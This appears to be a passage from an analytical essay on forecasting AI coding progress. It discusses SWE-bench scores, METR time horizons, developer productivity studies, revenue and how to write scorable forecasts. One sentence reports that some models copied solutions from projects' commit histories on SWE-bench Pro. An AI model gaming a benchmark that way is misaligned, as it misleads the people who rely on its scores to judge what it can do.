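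Accounting differences don't explain it either. According to Epoch AI, when customers buy access to a model through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share. This makes Anthropic look larger relative to OpenAI. But Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, so the total would be above $21 billion even without it.

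So customers paid far more than these respondents expected in a year when the coding score fell short of their forecasts. This fits the idea that the score misses much of the value, and is hard to reconcile with the view that benchmarks improve faster than anything people value. A patch that a maintainer would send back can still save its user time if fixing it is faster than starting from scratch. Besides bug fixes, customers pay for new programs, explanations, tests and a good deal that isn't programming.

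Revenue is a crude measure of useful work, though. It includes chat subscriptions and reflects prices and marketing, and companies may buy tools to try them out or because their managers insist. Respondents also overestimated one effect outside the benchmarks. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. The revenue result shows that high scores came with real demand, but not how much software the money bought.

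### How much more developers produce

Studies of developers' output address that question more directly. In a randomised trial METR ran in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI. The result was surprising because the best models could then solve roughly half of SWE-bench Verified. METR later wrote that the gap between test results and maintainers' judgements makes it slightly less surprising.

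In August 2025 it began repeating the trial with newer tools. For the ten developers who returned, METR (2026) estimated that AI made tasks 18% faster, with a confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. For 47 new developers the estimate was 4% faster. METR considers these estimates unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay, and between 30% and 50% held back some tasks that they might have had to do by hand. The trial therefore probably missed the people and tasks that gain most from AI.

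Self-reports suggest much bigger gains. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, technical workers estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew that such impressions had differed greatly from measured results in the past.

Company records avoid both problems but lack random assignment. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers compared the change in each developer's monthly output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same.

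Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, or 2.09 times the earlier rate. Some of that rise would have happened without AI, and in their main estimate He and colleagues put the gain from adopting and using it at 1.46 times. Two stricter methods put the average gain after adoption at only 14% and 18%, and neither result is significant at the 5% level. The researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

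The extra work doesn't look like padding, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61 and the share that developers later reverted stayed flat. But each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while automated reviews rose from 19% to 84%. He and colleagues stress that they measured volume, not the value of the code.

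The gain also varied widely across the company's code. Output rose by about 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. SWE-bench Verified consists of issues from long-established projects, the kind of code in which AI helped this company least. The comparison is loose, because the company's old core is in Ruby and its newer code uses other technology. But a high solve rate on mature code evidently didn't guarantee large gains in this company's older code.

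Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked at more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same calendar week a year earlier, because by the time of the study many apparent non-users were probably using AI in private. Then they measured output at successive stages. Developers who had adopted all the kinds of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, produced:

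- 17.3 times as many lines of code;
- 2.8 times as many commits, which are saved sets of changes;
- 2.5 times as many pull requests;
- 1.3 times as many releases, the finished versions that users install.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and this human effort. A value that far below 1 means extra code is a poor substitute for the people who check and release it, so even unlimited code would raise output only by a limited amount. In four app marketplaces, they found more new apps since mid-2025 but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months.

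This study can't judge software quality directly and leaves out most software that companies write for themselves, but it fits the other evidence well. SWE-bench scores measure a stage of the work that AI has greatly sped up, and METR's maintainers show why someone still has to review the results. A higher solve rate should help most where review is quick or absent, and much less in projects that merge a change only after a maintainer has read it.

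### What would settle the dispute

The simplest test is to repeat METR's review with the models of 2026. Maintainers, including some from Django, would review patches by Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 5 for recent issues that neither model could have seen in training. METR's earlier results imply that maintainers would merge about 57% of passing patches after the correction for noise. If that share holds for both models, discounted solve rates are a sound basis for forecasts. If it rises for the stronger model, solve rates have understated recent progress, and if it falls, they have exaggerated it.

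With 95 patches from a model, the corrected share would have a standard error of about 7 points, which is small enough to distinguish 57% from 85% but not from 65%. Showing that the discount is stable would therefore take several hundred patches from each model. The models should also get a chance to revise their patches after one round of comments, with METR's single-attempt rule as a separate condition.

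A second experiment would measure output. He and colleagues tried to estimate how much each new model generation added at the company, but when they tested a fictitious release in August 2025, it seemed to have as large an effect as the real ones. Randomly assigning developers to models would solve this problem. METR struggled to find developers willing to work without AI, but more developers might agree to use last year's model for a few months. Half would work with Opus 4.5 and half with Opus 5, whose solve rates in Vals AI's runs are about 20 points apart. The researchers would count the merged changes still in place several months later and the hours reviewers spent on them.

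If the developers with Opus 5 delivered clearly more, the rise in the score would have led to more useful work. If the two groups delivered about the same, even a perfect forecast of the rise would have done little to help predict what developers can deliver.

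## Which measure of coding ability is best to forecast?

Forecasters began to move away from SWE-bench Verified well before it saturated. A successor to the AI 2025 survey, run by AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, closed on 25 January 2026. It covered benchmark scores, revenue, how much AI speeds up developers, and public opinion. Apart from METR's time horizons, its benchmarks were all newer than *AI 2027*, so Verified was not among them. Others began to forecast SWE-bench Pro.

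A good measure to forecast leaves room for progress until the deadline and has a result that people can agree on. Ideally, it also tracks useful work. No measure does well on all three criteria, and results are hardest to agree on for the measures that track useful work most closely.

### A harder benchmark

Scale AI built SWE-bench Pro to be harder than Verified and less exposed to contamination. Its public tasks are in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript. They come from projects with strong copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code, and Scale AI hoped this would discourage AI developers from training on them. Other tasks use private code from startups. According to Scale AI, the best models at launch, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored 23.3% and 23.1% on the public tasks but only 14.9% and 17.8% on the private ones.

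The top public score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, although the starting score had seemed to leave years of room. That is a rise of 2.6 in log-odds, or 0.32 a month, about twice the long-run pace on SWE-bench Verified. Some of the rise had little to do with better models. Claude Sonnet 4 had 42.7% on Scale's leaderboard in October 2025, according to the description of Manifold's *Top SWE-Bench Pro score by Jan 1, 2027* (2025). Sonnet 4 is older than GPT-5, which had the top score at launch, so Scale had either left Sonnet 4 out at launch or changed how it ran the test. Either way, 23.3% was too low a starting score, and the step from there to 42.7% is about a third of the rise in log-odds.

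The same market is the clearest forecast for SWE-bench Pro. In May 2026 its 15 traders expected a top score of 86.2% on 1 January 2027. They gave a 44% chance to a score of 90% or more, 39% to one in the 80s and 3% to one in the 60s. On 14 September the software vendor Morph (2026) found a top score of 89.9%, from Claude Opus 5.5, in a collection of developers' own results. But the market settles on Scale's leaderboard, where the top score was 61.5%, from Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, and several of the strongest models had no entry. Unless Scale adds them by the end of the year, the market will settle in the 60s, and traders who judged the models well will lose their stakes.

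Around March 2026, one trader asked why the market gave a 78% chance to a gain of at least 25% in ten months, when GPT-5.4 had improved on GPT-5.2 by only about 2%. The trader was much too pessimistic about progress, but was still right in September under the market's rules.

Task quality is another problem. OpenAI estimated in a July 2026 audit that about 30% of Pro's public tasks are broken, and it therefore withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit, judged 15 to 24% of the cases unsolvable.

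Treating these shares as ceilings would have been a mistake. They imply a maximum score of about 70%, or of 76 to 85%, and developers have since reported scores above 85%, much as happened on Verified. Some scores may be inflated. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking site Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes.

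Forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, were no more accurate. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, the institute wrote that new results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Forecasters have very few past scores to extrapolate from when a benchmark is new, and the first scores may understate what models can do because of weak elicitation.

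### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon has no ceiling of 100%, which is its main attraction for forecasters. METR derives it in four steps:

1. Skilled people attempt a set of software tasks, and METR takes the average time of those who succeed as the task's length. If nobody succeeds, it uses an estimate.
2. The model attempts the same tasks.
3. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time.
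4. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it passes 80%.

If h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve, the chance p of success on a task of length t is given by

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β · (ln h − ln t).

Setting p to 80% gives an 80% horizon of h / 4^(1/β). A model that fails unpredictably has a flat curve, so its 80% horizon is far shorter than its 50% horizon. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) lists horizons from METR's data file. Claude Opus 4.5 had about 4.9 hours at 50% and 49 minutes at 80%, so β was about 0.77. Claude Opus 4.6 had about 12 hours and 70 minutes, so β was about 0.6. Between the two models, the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.4 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 1.4. A forecast of "the time horizon" is therefore ambiguous without a success rate.

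METR warns on its tracker page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To estimate the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs both shorter and longer tasks, including plenty that the model usually fails. According to Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), only 19 tasks in the suite take a human longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of these at least some of the time. The human times for the long tasks are also more often guesses. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to about 61 hours, compared with 2.7 to 10.4 hours for Opus 4.5. For Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May, it gave only a lower bound of 16 hours at 50%.

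Measured horizons also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR moved to a larger task suite, described in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. A forecast from 2025 could gain or lose accuracy without any change in the models.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons are less certain. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts would raise them by 28 to 47%. METR may also have given harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that remains untested and could change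 the doubling time as well as the horizons.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that every tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although the two steps are equal on METR's scale. A doubling time estimated partly from models in the 2-to-30-minute range may overstate how fast horizons will grow later.

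### What forecasters expected of time horizons in 2026

The table lists forecasts of the longest horizon by the end of 2026. The last column gives the doubling time each forecast implies, starting from the best horizon known at the time of the forecast.

| Forecaster | Date | Success rate | Forecast | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public, median | April–May 2026 | 80% | 3 hours | 8 months |
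| Experts, median | April–May 2026 | 80% | 3.4 hours | 7 months |
| Superforecasters, median | April–May 2026 | 80% | 3.5 hours | 7 months |
| Ajeya Cotra | January 2026 | 50% | 24 hours | 5 months |
| Ajeya Cotra, revised | By early March 2026 | 50% | over 100 hours | 3.3 months or less |
| *AI 2027* timelines model | April 2025 | 80% | about 120 hours | about 2.3 months |

The first three rows come from a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. The longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. Measured in doublings, almost 90% of the growth that the median expert expected by the end of December had happened within 18 days. A single large jump accounts for this, as it did for the 90% mark on Verified. But the forecast also implied slower growth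 than the recent trend, at a pace close to that of 2019 to 2025.

Cotra also started from the older trend in her January post on Planned Obsolescence, when the best 50% horizon was 4 hours and 49 minutes, from Opus 4.5. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by December. She raised this to 24 hours because growth seemed to have sped up, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of around 40. Within weeks, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. She concluded that AI agents were unlikely to still be failing half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress, and raised her estimate to over 100 hours.

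At about the same time, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland cut their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They did so because the new suite showed faster growth and new models had kept up the quick pace seen since 2024. Kokotajlo also now thinks AI would need an 80% horizon of one year to automate coding, down from three. Even with an exact forecast of horizons, forecasters would still need a great deal of judgement to say what AI could do at a given horizon.

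In its review of *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project found that 80% horizons had grown at 1.04 times the speed of a central trajectory from the scenario's timelines model, but at only 0.66 times the speed of the curve the group originally published, which contained an error. The 120 hours in the table, or three working weeks, come from the corrected trajectory. Horizons kept pace with that trajectory at the start of 2026 only because most of its growth comes later. Reaching 120 hours from Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours required more than five doublings in under eight months.

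Traders could bet on the pace of progress in Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026*, which copies a question from the AI 2026 survey. The market has 63 traders, and its prices imply a median of about 3.9 months. The doubling time comes from a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the record horizons over the twelve months before the latest record. One trader calculated that it would be 3.7 months if METR published nothing after Opus 4.6. Fitting a line makes the result less sensitive to one lucky measurement, but two years that end at the same horizon can then have different doubling times. Another trader noticed that the new suite had raised the late-2025 horizons, which makes growth in 2026 look slower.

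In February, traders on a broader Manifold market, *What will happen in 2026 related to AI*, put a 72% chance on a METR horizon above 40 hours. In June, they put a 96% chance on one above 20 hours.

METR's old tasks could not provide the measurements needed to judge whether those prices were right. As of 6 October, the tracker had logged no update since 8 May. On 20 November METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but the models were weaker on tasks that call for judgement. For example, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

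The year-end questions may now be awkward to settle. Under the Manifold market's rules, a new suite counts if it is a "clear successor" whose tasks are about as hard as old tasks of the same length. Lifland, the judge, will have to decide whether more open-ended tasks meet that condition.

People also dispute whether horizons on test tasks reflect real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam cites data on OpenAI's internal use of AI, where the 80% horizon on real research tasks grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict. He thinks test makers favour clear-cut tasks because a machine can grade them. This is a serious objection to reading horizons literally, although staff may also hand over messier tasks as models improve, which would lower the measured growth.

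Cotra doubts that measuring ability by task length works at all for very long tasks. Debugging one failing test is hard to divide among several people, but a month of programming is usually a collection of smaller jobs. If an agent can reliably do 80-hour tasks and other agents can divide up the work, the length of the whole project may no longer matter much. She thinks dividing projects this way probably won't work completely, because people on large projects benefit from understanding how the parts fit together, but that it might work for a surprisingly wide range of software.

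### A combined index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks, 37 when Cotra wrote in January, into one score. Faults in any single benchmark therefore matter less, and Epoch AI can add harder tests as old ones become too easy. Cotra forecast a top score of 169 by the end of 2026. The best model then had 154, and the top score had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so the forecast almost exactly matched the trend.

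Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026* copies another question from the AI 2026 survey. In March its 24 traders were slightly more optimistic, with an implied median of about 172.

The index's units mean little to most people. Cotra translated a score of 169 into about 85% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, then guessed 80% because progress tends to slow near the top of a benchmark. The index also covers much more than code, so it can rise without any improvement in programming.

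Deciding which models to include is also difficult. METR investigated Anthropic's internal research in the autumn of 2026 and used Anthropic's own version of the index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* (2026) reports that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That figure includes models Anthropic had not released. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could instead be read as showing one jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. The Manifold question counts only scores that Epoch AI reports, so a forecast can be right about the index and still miss a change of pace inside the companies.

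### Revenue and the speed-up of developers' work

Revenue has no ceiling and shows what customers will pay for, but it has been hard to forecast. In the AI 2025 survey, Cotra predicted about $17 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined, which was close to the median forecast but far below the actual figure. For December 2026 she forecast an annualised $110 billion, with a wide range of $60 billion to $300 billion between her 20th and 80th percentiles. *AI 2027* did better on 2025, forecasting $18 billion for OpenAI against an actual figure of about $20 billion. Its scenario has the leading company at $55 billion in 2026.

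December's revenue will not be known until 2027. Outsiders have had to rely mostly on figures that companies disclose selectively or that reporters get from unnamed sources. Anthropic's recent stock market listing should help, since listed companies have to publish regular accounts, but those accounts may not report coding revenue separately.

The speed-up that AI gives developers, often called uplift, is nearer to what most people want to know. An uplift of 2 means that developers do their work twice as fast. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, estimates a present coding uplift of 2 and assumes that the part above 1 doubles every five months:

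uplift after m months = 1 + (2 − 1) · 2^(m/5).

The formula gives an uplift of 3 after five months and 5 after ten. It subtracts 1 because an uplift of 1 means no help. The starting value is very uncertain. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, from METR's trial, as roughly a lower bound, while an Anthropic staff survey in April 2026 averaged 4. By the autumn, Anthropic employees using its strongest internal model told METR they were about 12 times as productive.

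A forecasting question about uplift is of little use without a fixed method of measurement, because it could resolve anywhere between 1.04 and 12. The overall speed of research is a somewhat more reliable target. METR attributed most of the acceleration at Anthropic to AI. If progress ran at 1.9 times its old speed and AI caused at least half of the gain, AI alone raised the speed to between about 1.45 and 1.9 times the old speed. Mowshowitz reports that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. *AI 2027* forecast an uplift of 1.9 for AI software research by the end of 2026. Early in the year, the AI Futures Project judged that progress was behind that forecast, but by November the forecast looked about right or a little high. The comparison is loose, because progress on an index and the speed of software research are different quantities.

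### Writing a forecast that can be scored

The doubling time of METR's time horizons is probably the best single measure of coding ability to forecast, because most changes in the analysis affect it little. It is still sensitive to the choice of tasks, so a forecast should name the task suite. Uplift matters more, but forecasts of it are hard to score until people agree on how to measure it.

Whatever the measure, the forecast should specify the benchmark version, the source of the scores and the rule on attempts. On SWE-bench Pro in September, the choice between Scale's leaderboard and developers' figures made a 28-point difference. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models submit up to 999 answers per task and use far more computation than usual. Repeated submission raised scores on all five benchmarks where they tested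 it, including Pro. Telling the model whether each answer was correct helped most on Pro and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions. The paper recommends reporting scores over a range of budgets, and a forecaster can at least state the budget a forecast assumes.

Percentages are easier to extrapolate in log-odds. The leading score on Scale's leaderboard in October 2025 was 43.6%. Adding 0.15 to its log-odds each month, the long-run pace on SWE-bench Verified, gives about 87% for 1 January 2027, very close to what Manifold's traders expected in May. That pace comes from a fit that includes later data, so nobody could have made exactly this forecast at the time. The trader who reasoned from the last 2-point gain was extrapolating from the difference between two models, which is mostly noise. Time horizons are likewise easier to extrapolate using the logarithm of their length.

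A forecaster should also state a ceiling. If only a share c of the problems can be solved, ln(p / (c − p)) replaces the usual log-odds. Take a score of 80% and a further gain of 1 on this scale:

- With a ceiling of 100%, the score rises to about 92%.
- With a ceiling of 95%, it rises to 89%.
- With a ceiling of 85%, it rises to 83%.

Audits have suggested ceilings that were too low for both Verified and Pro, so it is safer to spread the probability over several possible ceilings than to pick one. Ignoring the ceiling also causes errors. Epoch AI found that some respondents to the AI 2025 survey forecast RE-Bench scores above 1.82, the maximum implied by the survey's notes.

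Asking forecasters for dates as well as levels can reveal assumptions that either question alone might miss. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when an AI would complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the public 2037. Growth from the experts' forecast of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to 8 hours in 2030 implies a doubling time of roughly two and a half to three years, compared with seven months during 2026. It seems more likely that many experts never compared their two answers than that they expected such a sharp slowdown, though some may have had reasons to expect one. At a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months, Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours would have grown to 8 hours by the autumn of 2026.

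Finally, it helps to forecast several measures at once, including some that are not benchmarks. In January Cotra also gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each of five easier tasks by the end of 2026, and about a 20% chance for each of five harder ones. In August she scored these forecasts on Planned Obsolescence. Claude models had finished two Pokémon games, and several AI systems had perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. No AI had come close to organising a wedding for 100 guests. She thought progress on the tasks was 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted, with mathematics well ahead and logistics about on schedule. She warned that she had chosen the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI than most real work.
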